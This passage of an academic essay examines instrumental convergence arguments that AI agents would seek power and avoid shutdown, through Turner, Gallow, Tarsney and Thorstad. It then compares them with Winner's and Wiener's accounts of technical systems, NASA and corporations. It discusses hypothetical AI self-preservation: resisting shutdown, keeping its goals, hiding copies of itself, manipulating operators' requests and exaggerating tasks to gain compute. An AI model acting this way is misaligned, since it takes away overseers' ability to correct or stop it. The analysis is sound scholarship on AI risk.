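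The general proof uses rearrangements instead of rankings. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list all the ways of swapping its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions favor each of two actions. Suppose the final outcomes reachable through the first action include a copy of those reachable through the second, with only the labels changed. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many versions favor the first action as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, therefore, a patient player avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

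How often an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on its goal. If it likes three of the four outcomes equally and dislikes only the fourth, shutdown is the disliked outcome in one case out of four. In the other three, the agent gains nothing by staying on. The agent's patience also matters. An agent that cares only about its next step has no use for later options, and when rewards are random and independent, it is as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on.

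Seeking power can sometimes be the worse choice because it takes longer. Suppose a traveller can go to a large station with trains to three towns, or take a quicker road to a small station that serves only two of them. The large station gives more power, but if each town is equally likely to be the favourite, the small station is the better choice two times in three. Turner and colleagues also note that options are of little use to an agent that can't find them. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly extends the theory to imperfect agents by relating the power a state gives a perfect agent to the power it gives one whose performance is within a fixed margin of perfect.

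The model is highly simplified. It has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and its policy is optimal, which real learned policies rarely are. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but have no formal account of when seeking power takes power from others.

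### What training does to the count

The 24 rankings in the small case are equally likely only if nothing favours one over another, but developers train systems in order to favour some. Suppose training gives the agent a score of 10 for shutting down when its operators ask, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. The agent then shuts down when they ask, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of those scores would favour staying on.

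Suppose instead that training works with probability p, and that when it fails the agent gets one of the 24 rankings at random. The agent then stays on against its operators' wishes with probability (1 − p) × 3/4. If p is greater than one third, shutdown is more likely than not, so the theorem's majority disappears well before training becomes reliable. If p is 90 per cent, 7.5 per cent of agents still resist. With 999 outcomes instead of three, that figure rises only to about 10 per cent, because the extra outcomes matter only when training has failed. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

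One such difficulty comes from the condition "when its operators ask". An agent that always valued shutdown most would switch itself off immediately and be useless, so the high score has to depend on the request. But if shutting down on request scores 10 and carrying on with the job scores 3, the agent gains by provoking a request. If the scores are reversed, it gains by preventing one. Training therefore has to produce an agent that does what its operators ask without trying to influence whether they ask.

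### Is it rational to pursue whatever would be useful?

Bostrom argued that because certain goals are useful, agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks this inference is a mistake. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and improve its own intelligence. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on the time and resources it takes, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

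Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that arguments for instrumental convergence need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, buying a faster processor may improve a chess robot's chances of winning compared with doing nothing, but reduce them compared with spending the same money on a tutor.

Gallow then tests directly whether an agent would be likely to pursue the things on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a score, every outcome has the same chance of a high score, and the scores are independent of each other. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even when one of them is shutdown.

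This is consistent with the three quarters in the small case, which depends on Sia being able to choose among A, B and C herself. If dice chose for her after she stayed on, she would compare shutdown with the average of the three, and her odds of preferring to stay on would be even. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is therefore about control over what happens next, and it applies to survival only where survival brings that control.

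Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with several possible results is scored by their average, which tends to be middling, so an act with one certain result is more often the best option (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In his example with three acts, their chances of being the best option are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to pick the first prize. She compares the better of two results with a single fixed one. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

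The remaining bias is towards acts that bring more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, there is only a one-in-five chance that today's is the best. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines offering her a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. A Sia with random goals is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

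He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

The Russian roulette case also shows how strange Sia's desires are. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips, hate one with 1,001, and care intensely about how many times she pulled the trigger. The goals that Omohundro and Bostrom discuss have more structure. A chess robot values similar amounts of chess similarly, and it regards every future in which it is dead as equally bad. Survival and resources are useful for a goal like that much more often than they are for Sia's. Gallow could fairly answer that this assumes something about the agent's goals, whereas Bostrom had offered a way to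 make predictions without knowing them.

Keeping one's goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, has other critics. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require it, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. A reader replied under a LessWrong post of the same title that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by the AIs' present values, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for very useful AIs that are not. The reply seems right as a prediction. An agent deciding today whether to allow a change to its goal will use the goal it has today, so an agent that wants paperclips will try to prevent a change that it expects to result in fewer of them. This doesn't settle whether an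 agent that allowed the change would be irrational.

### Where power gives no prediction

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He also draws an agent's goals at random, but does not assume that the scores of different outcomes are independent. He requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that happen only with some probability. "Wider" can mean several things, and how strongly he can predict power-seeking depends on which meaning applies.

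| What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and something more | More likely than not |
| An improvement on the other position in every direction | Certain |
| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not |

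Survival roughly fits the first row. Staying alive removes no options, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information also fits in the weaker sense that it never removes an option, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or energy may come close to fitting the second row if it helps with whatever the agent wants.

Gallow thinks such results are uninteresting if the definition of power guarantees them. Tarsney answers that they also show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6 to it on a scale from 0 to 1, a more powerful position is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt to gain that position is worth nothing. The agent will make the attempt if the risk of failure is below one third. If its present position is worth 0.85, it will make the attempt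 only if the risk is below about 6 per cent.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what random agents will do. His proof uses four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome instead of leaving it a 1/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. To predict which position a random agent will probably choose, we would have to know which kind of agent is more common.

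This problem largely disappears when an agent has the option of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to try. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone else than that of an AI living among many rivals, as even the most powerful people do today. Developers also have some influence over the risk, since they can make the attempt less likely to succeed or make the alternative more attractive to the AI.

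### How much power, and at whose expense?

Thorstad accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals. He argues that Carlsmith's conclusion also requires showing that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

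The usual informal argument is that AI systems will be misaligned, and that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is harmless, as in a system that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea. A catastrophe, Thorstad argues, requires an agent that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or that wants something else enough to outweigh it. The familiar examples of training gone wrong show much milder misalignment. In one, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, a system that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

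These systems were very simple, and Thorstad expects more capable ones to understand what people mean. Using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The conversation shows that the model could predict what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent with a long task and real power. An agent can understand what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does with a victim. Bostrom took this distinction from Hume, and better understanding alone does not make an agent care. Still, Thorstad has weakened one part of Bostrom's case. Systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing do not get their goals by a random draw from all possible goals, and such training seems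 unlikely to produce an obsession with counting sand.

His first objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it shows only that many agents would avoid shutdown. That would help explain why people could not stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that any machine would try. Tarsney's discussion of rivalry suggests a partial reply. People need not compete for power. If friends ordering a pizza are all willing to go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. An agent with a modest goal that conflicts with what its operators want may therefore have reason to take away their ability to switch it off. How far it would go depends on how hard they try to stop it and on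 its alternatives, such as hiding a copy of itself or making itself too useful to lose. The theorem doesn't show which of these it would choose.

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has more states than the waking world, the counting argument implies that most agents will prefer to go there, and that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and we can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

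This is a good objection to counting, but Omohundro's original argument never relied on counting. The chess robot would avoid Dreamland, where there is no chess, for the same reason that it avoids being switched off. Unlike Sia's goal, the robot's goal has a structure that makes the argument for survival work without a theorem. The next question is whether training will produce goals like the robot's, which Thorstad's last objection addresses.

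He argues that we learn little about an agent's likely goals by counting the possible ones. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of his values would make him prefer one of the many crimes he could commit instead, but he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing and character made those other values unlikely from the start. He thinks that even with imperfect moral learning and training data, a superintelligence would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

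The comparison with a human upbringing assumes much of what is in dispute. Parents begin with a child who shares their evolved emotions, but Bostrom's point about possible minds was that a machine need not share any of them. A superintelligence might conclude that shutting it down would be better for humanity and still not want to be shut down. Training may well make it want what is better for humanity, but showing that training does this reliably requires evidence about training.

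Tarsney, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, also questions how much proof we should demand. He writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will have power-seeking tendencies "would be more than enough to worry about". He doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and gives no estimate for systems whose goals come from training. Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk from AI should be strong enough to match the attention governments now give that risk. The two could agree about every theorem and still disagree about policy, because a probability too low to justify believing in a catastrophe may be high enough to justify precautions.

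### The version that survives

These objections defeat the claim that almost any intelligent agent will seek power, whatever its goals, but not a narrower claim about agents that meet three conditions. The agent chooses its actions for their effects some way into the future, it could achieve more of its goal with more time or resources, and it doesn't care enough about human control to give way when people want to stop it. Such an agent has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, keep its goal from being changed and gather resources, and it will act on that reason whenever it expects to gain more than it risks. The reason is strongest when near-absolute power is within reach and the agent expects to achieve little of its goal otherwise.

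The milk-fetching AI doesn't meet these conditions, because extra resources would only delay the milk. An agent that has learned to value shutting down on request doesn't meet them either. Omohundro's chess robot meets all of them, as would a machine whose goal was to prove theorems or make paperclips. We could predict how such a machine would behave without knowing which of these goals it had, but we would need to know that its goal was open-ended and that it put little value on human control. There is no theorem about how often training will produce an agent like that.

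## Where do the two arguments agree, and where do they part?

The large organisations Winner describes do some of the things that a machine with an open-ended goal would have reason to do. The table pairs his five forms of reverse adaptation with the closest items on Bostrom's list.

| Pattern in Winner | Nearest item in Bostrom | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the markets it depends on | Acquiring resources | Good |
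| Influencing the politicians and officials who should limit it | None by name, but survival and keeping one's goals both give a reason to prevent interference | Fairly good |
| Finding a new mission when the old one is finished | Survival | Good for survival, but the opposite of keeping one's goals |
| Cultivating the needs it serves | Acquiring resources | Loose |
| Finding or creating a crisis | Acquiring resources | Loose |

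The two arguments match well on markets, but not exactly. A steel company may buy a coal mine to secure its supply rather than to get more coal, and Winner thinks this desire for certainty is what makes large systems grow. Gallow found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which is closer to Winner's idea than anything on Bostrom's list, though the bias can be small in Gallow's model.

The last two patterns depend on a public that pays for the system and can be persuaded to pay more, and the chess robot has no such public. An AI system that relied on its operators for computing power might exaggerate the difficulty of its task to get more, which would be something like announcing a shortage. But such a system might also get resources in many other ways, whereas a power company or a defence ministry often relies mainly on persuasion.

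### What happens to the original purpose

Winner and Bostrom both list survival, but for different reasons. In Winner's account, when a system's original purpose becomes "dysfunctional", the people in charge change the purpose so that the system can survive. Bostrom's agent instead seeks to survive so that it can achieve its final goal.

NASA is a useful test because its main task in the 1960s was so definite. Suppose engineers in 1961 had built an artificial agent whose only final goal was to land people on the Moon and bring them back safely before 1970. Until the summer of 1969, the agent would have behaved much like NASA, seeking money, skilled staff and reliable suppliers, and opposing budget cuts. After the landing, it would have had almost nothing left to do, though it might have kept checking that the astronauts really had returned. NASA looked for other work, including the space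 shuttle, which the agent would have had no use for.

The difference is just as clear if the agent's goal is open-ended. Suppose it wants as many Moon landings as possible, and Congress offers to keep it running if it lets engineers change its goal to building shuttles. The agent would see this as hardly better than closure, since there would be no more landings either way. It would even agree to close if another agency could land more people with the same money. NASA, by contrast, accepted the shuttle, and its managers would have been very unusual if they had volunteered to close in favour of a better agency.

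An outsider can't tell whether an organisation has changed its ends without first deciding what they were, and official statements of purpose are often broad enough to cover almost anything. NASA's purpose may always have been to explore space, with the Moon as just one destination. In that case the shuttle was a new means to an old end, and NASA was behaving like Bostrom's agent. Winner's best evidence against this reading is the argument he says NASA made for every project, that the country should not let the team fall apart. Someone who cared only about exploration would have argued from what there was to explore.

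Instrumental convergence can also explain part of NASA's behaviour if we apply it to the people involved instead of the agency. An engineer wanted interesting work, a contractor wanted profits, and a member of Congress from Houston wanted to be re-elected. Keeping NASA going helped with all of these very different final goals, and the organisation gave up its original goal because people were protecting their own. Reverse adaptation in an organisation may therefore often be instrumental convergence among its members, though Winner would add that working in such a system also changes what they want.

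### The actor, the evidence and the remedy

NASA kept its name, its buildings and much of its staff while its purpose changed. Advanced software could instead keep its purpose while its hardware and memories changed. Bostrom points out that software agents might copy themselves, exchange memories and redesign their own thinking, which would make it hard to say where one agent ended and another began. He suggests it might then be better to tell them apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, a program that lost its goal would hardly have survived, even if it kept its hardware.

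The older argument also requires much less foresight, because nobody has to plan the overall result. People carry habits of efficiency from their work into the rest of their lives, managers try to control whatever their systems depend on, and organisations that fail to protect themselves may disappear. Bostrom's agent, by contrast, resists being switched off because it has worked out what would happen to its goal if it were off. This makes the agent harder to anticipate in one respect, since a good enough planner could use a method that nobody has tried. Companies and ministries mostly protect themselves by methods that have worked before, such as lobbying and advertising, so a regulator can study earlier cases.

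Different evidence also bears on the two arguments. Winner describes what large systems have done since the nineteenth century, so a historian could cite organisations that closed when their work was done as evidence against him. Bostrom describes what a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably do if someone built one. His claim could be true even if nobody ever builds one, and nothing in the history of NASA could refute it. The older theorists had much more to observe, but their theory is also much more open to counterexamples.

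Readers who accept Bostrom's argument will naturally concentrate on the machine, and want its makers to give it a better goal before switching it on or to confine it until they know more about it. This would not have helped with NASA, which had one of the clearest goals any government has set. Winner thinks it makes little difference who runs a large system, so changing the management would not help much either. He expects that if people's wants were truly independent of what the systems supply, there would probably be fewer such systems, and they would be less developed. In his last chapter he suggests occasionally disconnecting a technology for a while to find out how people depend on it. That is sensible advice about a road network, but it would be dangerous to rely on it with a machine that expected to be disconnected and had reasons to prevent it.

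### Norbert Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

By the time Ellul's book appeared in English, Norbert Wiener had been writing about goal-directed machines for two decades. His work began with a wartime attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the device had to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state and a goal.

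In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this into a definition that applies equally to animals and machines. They compared a clock with a torpedo that seeks its target. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's own movement is not directed towards any final state. The torpedo's movement is directed towards reaching its target. If the target turns, signals from it show how far off course the torpedo is, and the torpedo corrects its path. Engineers call this negative feedback, and it does not always work well. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a machine that corrects too strongly will swing further and further from side to side, and that patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water in much the same way.

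Purpose in this sense is not enough for instrumental convergence. The torpedo has a goal and overcomes some obstacles, but it destroys itself when it succeeds, and it can't get more fuel. To have a reason to survive or gather resources, a machine needs a goal that its later actions could still affect, and it must be able to compare different ways of reaching that goal. The 1943 paper took a small step in this direction by distinguishing behaviour that relies on prediction from behaviour that only follows a target. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, relies on prediction when it runs towards where the mouse will be.

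Wiener's example of a more capable machine was the draughts program Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. It scored each legal move with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move and the squares they commanded. Between games, it used its record to adjust the weights in favour of positions that had led to wins. Wiener reported in 1960 that a program like this could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel had written all the program's rules, but for a while he regularly lost to it. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at draughts and could beat the program again once he had improved.

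Samuel put mobility on the list because good players had found that it helps to keep one's options open. Turner and colleagues later proved something similar for a much wider class of problems. But Samuel's program isn't evidence for their theorem, because he had programmed it to favor mobility and it only had to learn how strongly.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. He was answering the common claim that a machine's makers can always step in, because it can do only what they put into it. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because he has a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could likewise win on points at the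 cost of the nation's survival, if the rules of the game left survival out. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere once a machine has started, we need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want.

This is what is now called misalignment, but Wiener did not take the further step that Omohundro took half a century later. His factory never tries to stop the owner from switching it off; the owner just finds out too late. Wiener came closest to that step when he compared machines to slaves. He thought that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but can't have both completely. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master. But a slave has a life of his own to care about, and Wiener did not explain why a machine with no such life would try to control anyone, which instrumental convergence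 is an attempt to explain.

Wiener also saw the limits of the obvious precautions. He would not have wanted to ride in the first self-driving car unless it had a handle for taking over. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against a danger that engineers already understand, as when they design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding, but offered little protection against one that nobody has recognised. Elkus remarks in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* that each generation of engineers since the 1940s has rediscovered Wiener's problem and proposed roughly the same remedy, which is to specify more carefully what the machine should do.

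### Has the loss of control already happened?

Ellul's followers can reply that such precautions come too late. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) argues that the loss of control Bostrom fears has already happened. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. On this account, modern society pursues efficiency instead of any end that people have chosen, and Ellul has shown why people cannot redirect it.

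Heystee would not call technique "rogue", because the word suggests an enemy that frustrates people. On Heystee's account, schools and workplaces teach people to want what technique can provide, so people rarely feel any conflict with it. This is close to Winner's account of reverse adaptation, except that Heystee applies the idea to society as a whole.

Heystee finds three mistakes in the warnings of Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. Both look for a particular machine that might go wrong, although in society as Ellul describes it there is "no machine that we could switch off". Both assume that people can still steer the development of AI. And both place the loss of control in the future, which suggests that people are in control now. Heystee objects that talk of future machines distracts from a present problem, but does not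 dismiss the risk from a superintelligent machine and is willing to leave its likelihood to technical experts.

The claim about steering matters most for AI, but the argument for it is weak. Following Ellul, Heystee says that nuclear power could not have come without the nuclear bomb, so societies can't take the good techniques and leave the bad. The bomb may have had to come first, but many countries, including Germany and South Korea, have since run nuclear power stations without building one. Heystee also attributes the growth of AI to the need to process ever more data, rather than to curiosity or money. That is hard to believe, given how much the industry has raised from investors.

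A more general reply is that the members of a society with poor aims can still change course. For example, Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a public campaign about its cost, noise and effects on the atmosphere. Winner includes the airliner among the projects that resembled NASA's search for work, and Boeing and Seattle certainly needed it. The resistance to Congress came from people who wanted the airliner, and there were not enough of them. Nothing in the project itself predicted Congress's decision and prevented it.

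Heystee concedes in a footnote that if enough individuals take a stand, they could change the direction of society. If so, technique is not out of control by Heystee's own definition, since there is a way to bring it back. Heystee could answer that this possibility means little when upbringing and work have taught nearly everyone not to want such a change. That is a serious worry, and it may describe some societies well. But people who have been persuaded can change their minds, and the system then loses its defenders. Changing their minds would not help if a machine had taken away their means of acting. Writers on AI risk use "disempowerment" to mean this loss of the means to act, and Heystee gives no reason to think it has happened.

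### Is a corporation a goal-directed agent?

The business corporation falls between Winner's systems and Bostrom's agent. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had already counted corporations, along with armies and government bureaus, among the "machines of flesh and blood". The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes the fullest case for treating corporations as agents. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) applies a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation gathers information, stores it in files and in its employees' heads, draws conclusions through its business procedures, and spends money to carry out its plans.

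A corporation can also act against its most powerful members. Apple forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which Kuipers thinks would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. He argues that a corporation makes decisions through quarrels among its managers, as a brain does through competing signals among neurons. He also argues that corporations do not die of old age and that those that accumulate and protect wealth survive competition, so they develop a drive to survive and try to influence the voters and laws that could threaten them. He doubted that robots would necessarily have such a drive, because people design them. Omohundro argues that a robot could acquire a reason to survive just by planning, without any history of competition.

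*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. We can predict an agent's actions from its goals and infer its goals from its actions. Corporations often meet this practical test for agency. For example, anyone who assumes that an airline pursues profit can predict fairly well what it will do with an unprofitable route.

Takeovers are a harder test, because they can separate the survival of a company from the interests of its owners. Suppose a rival offers far more for the shares than they are worth, and plans to absorb the company. An agent whose final goal was to enrich its shareholders would accept, just as the agent that wanted Moon landings would make way for a better agency. Directors often resist instead, sometimes with a "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile purchase very expensive. According to Kuipers, the courts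 of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, ruled in 1985 that a board could resist a takeover if the takeover threatened the company's policy or effectiveness and the response was reasonable. In 1986 they ruled that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get the highest price for the shareholders. The law thus tries to keep the company to its official goal when its managers have most reason to put survival first, whereas Bostrom's agent would keep to its final goal without a court.

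The best argument against comparing corporations with AI is that a corporation's members have aims of their own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reviews the legal theories of the corporation, including the view that it has a reality and interests of its own, and concludes that the comparison fails because people make up a corporation and its decisions can be traced to them. This alone does not show that a corporation is not an agent, since one could also trace the chess robot's moves to its circuits. But employees, unlike circuits, can act on their own aims. Winner cites research on organisations in which departments used the information they held to pursue their own purposes and frustrate central control. Employees can also refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Kuipers compares people in a corporation to the cells of a body, but cells cannot judge what the body does and object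 to it.

A corporation therefore pursues its goals only as far as its members cooperate, which limits how dangerous it can become and leaves room for it to improve. Kuipers denies that a corporation has a conscience, but notes that the law lets it consider its workers, its customers and the environment if it can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders.

The limit would weaken if companies replaced their employees with AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that badly organised companies run by AI agents would run out of money and computing power, leaving those that pursued a coherent set of goals. The lower-level AI workers might not share those goals, but they would have less influence over what the company did. The paper uses instrumental convergence to argue that such companies would generally obey the law even if none of their AI systems cared about it, presumably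 because a company that wants resources does not want to pay fines. This would work as long as the authorities could detect an offence and collect the fine. Otherwise, wanting to keep its resources would also give a company a reason to hide its offences or move its money and computing power out of reach.

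## What did historians and sociologists of technology say against the older theories?

Heilbroner admitted in 1967 that he knew of no empirical studies to support his theory, and ten years later Winner left the testing of his own to others. STS researchers began to supply evidence in the 1980s, mostly as case histories. They would study one machine through trade magazines, patents and company records, interview the engineers where they could, and work out who had wanted what. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports their charge that Ellul's and Winner's accounts of technical change were empirically inadequate. MacKenzie and Wajcman had no objection to studying the effects of technology, but they thought that people who studied only effects had skipped the earlier question of what had shaped the technology. Pittinsky (2019) quotes the passage in *The Social Shaping of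 Technology (SST)*.

### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that only hindsight makes the bicycle's development look like a direct line from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low, chain-driven machine that people ride today. Earlier histories had described such a line and treated a few other designs as oddities. Some of those designs were modified high-wheelers that were sold in the 1880s as serious rivals. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain to the rear wheel and now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure.

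To explain which designs survived, Pinch and Bijker first look for the *relevant social groups*, meaning groups of people who attach the same meaning to the machine. They then ask what problems each group had with it and which designs offered a solution. The high-wheeler's riders were mostly young men with money and nerve who wanted sport. At a given rate of pedalling, they could go faster only on a bigger wheel, so makers built bigger wheels, up to 56 inches on one model of 1892. Women and older men worried that the machine could throw them over the handlebars when the wheel hit a stone, which led to designs with a lower front wheel and a saddle further back. Even people who hated bicycles count as a relevant group, since they threw stones at cyclists and pushed sticks into their wheels.

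STS researchers use the term *interpretive flexibility* for the idea that different groups can see the same artefact as different things, with different problems to solve. Pinch and Bijker write that the high-wheeled bicycle was both a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", and that each led to its own line of new designs. They deny that there is "one best way" to design an artefact, whereas Ellul thought experts could find it.

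By 1898 this variety was gone, and "safety bicycle" was understood to mean a machine with low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*, and it can happen without anyone solving the original problem. The makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat dangerously high and far forward. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high wheels did not consider vibration a problem. Most engineers disliked the tyre too, and messenger boys laughed at it. Then a racing bicycle with air tyres outpaced all its rivals, and before long no serious racer would use anything else. Sportsmen and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster.

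Ellul could claim part of this story, because on the race track a stopwatch settled the choice of tyre much as he said measurement would. Pinch and Bijker answer that people could have judged bicycles by something other than speed, or doubted that a race track was a fair test for ordinary roads. That is a good answer to automatism. But none of the groups decided that air tyres would be fast, and the result surprised nearly all of them. People could influence which contest mattered, but not which tyre would win it. (The cycling historian Nick Clayton later complained that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary histories, though the argument against a single best design doesn't depend on every detail.)

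### Automated machine tools

Factory workers usually have to use the machines their employer buys, whereas cyclists could choose among rival ones. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) describes how American industry automated its machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. In the 1940s, engineers had two main ways to do this for parts made in small batches. With *record-playback*, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which then guided it through the rest. With *numerical control*, a programmer described the part in numbers and converted these into instructions, so no machinist had to make the first one.

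Two engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as comparable machines of the time. An operator could erase mistakes from the tape and cut out the pauses where the machinist had stopped to measure. Kurt Vonnegut, who was then a publicist for the company, based the recording of Rudy Hertz in *Player Piano* on this project. The automation expert John Diebold thought the system was a very good solution for small workshops. But General Electric gave it up, and the company made no effort to sell the system after accepting a large order for numerical control equipment in 1949.

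Noble found several reasons, some of them technical. Errors in recording added to errors in playback, and the aircraft industry wanted far more accuracy than existing machines could deliver. The Air Force was also starting to want parts that required cutting along five axes at once, which no machinist could do by hand. Another reason was commercial. General Electric sold its controls to the builders of machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Meanwhile, the military was paying to develop numerical control. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Eglash's outline of an earlier essay by Noble, puts that spending at $62 million and describes the early machines as poor performers that cost too much for small firms.

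The remaining reason was control of the workforce. In January 1946 some 15,000 workers in Schenectady joined a national strike against General Electric, and by March they had won a rise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, who became vice president for labour relations, reportedly told a management meeting that employees thought they were "in the driver's seat", and that this must never happen again. Record-playback would have kept machinists at the centre of production, because every new part needed a new recording. One machinery engineer summed up the objection as "Do what I say, not what I do". Orrin Livingston, a consultant on the project, recalled that managers preferred numerical control because they could write down what they wanted in their offices and hand it to someone, without getting their hands dirty or having to argue.

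Noble cannot show how much each reason contributed. The Air Force would have wanted five-axis cutting even if every machinist had been docile, and many of his witnesses were recalling events from thirty years earlier. Nobody finished developing record-playback, so we don't know how well it would have worked, and Noble himself calls it speculation that workers would have gained from it. But even the technical reasons depended on the customer, because most jobs in the metal trades were well within a machinist's ability, and five-axis cutting mattered only because the Air Force wanted it and could pay for it.

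The Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble* describes the polarised reception of Noble's book. In an exchange between Kuttner and Fallows in The New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, objected that aerospace firms owned fewer than 10 per cent of numerically controlled machines. He wrote that work had become more skilled in the small workshops that were the machines' main users. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but thought Noble had implied that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. That implication would fit poorly with Noble's opposition to determinism.

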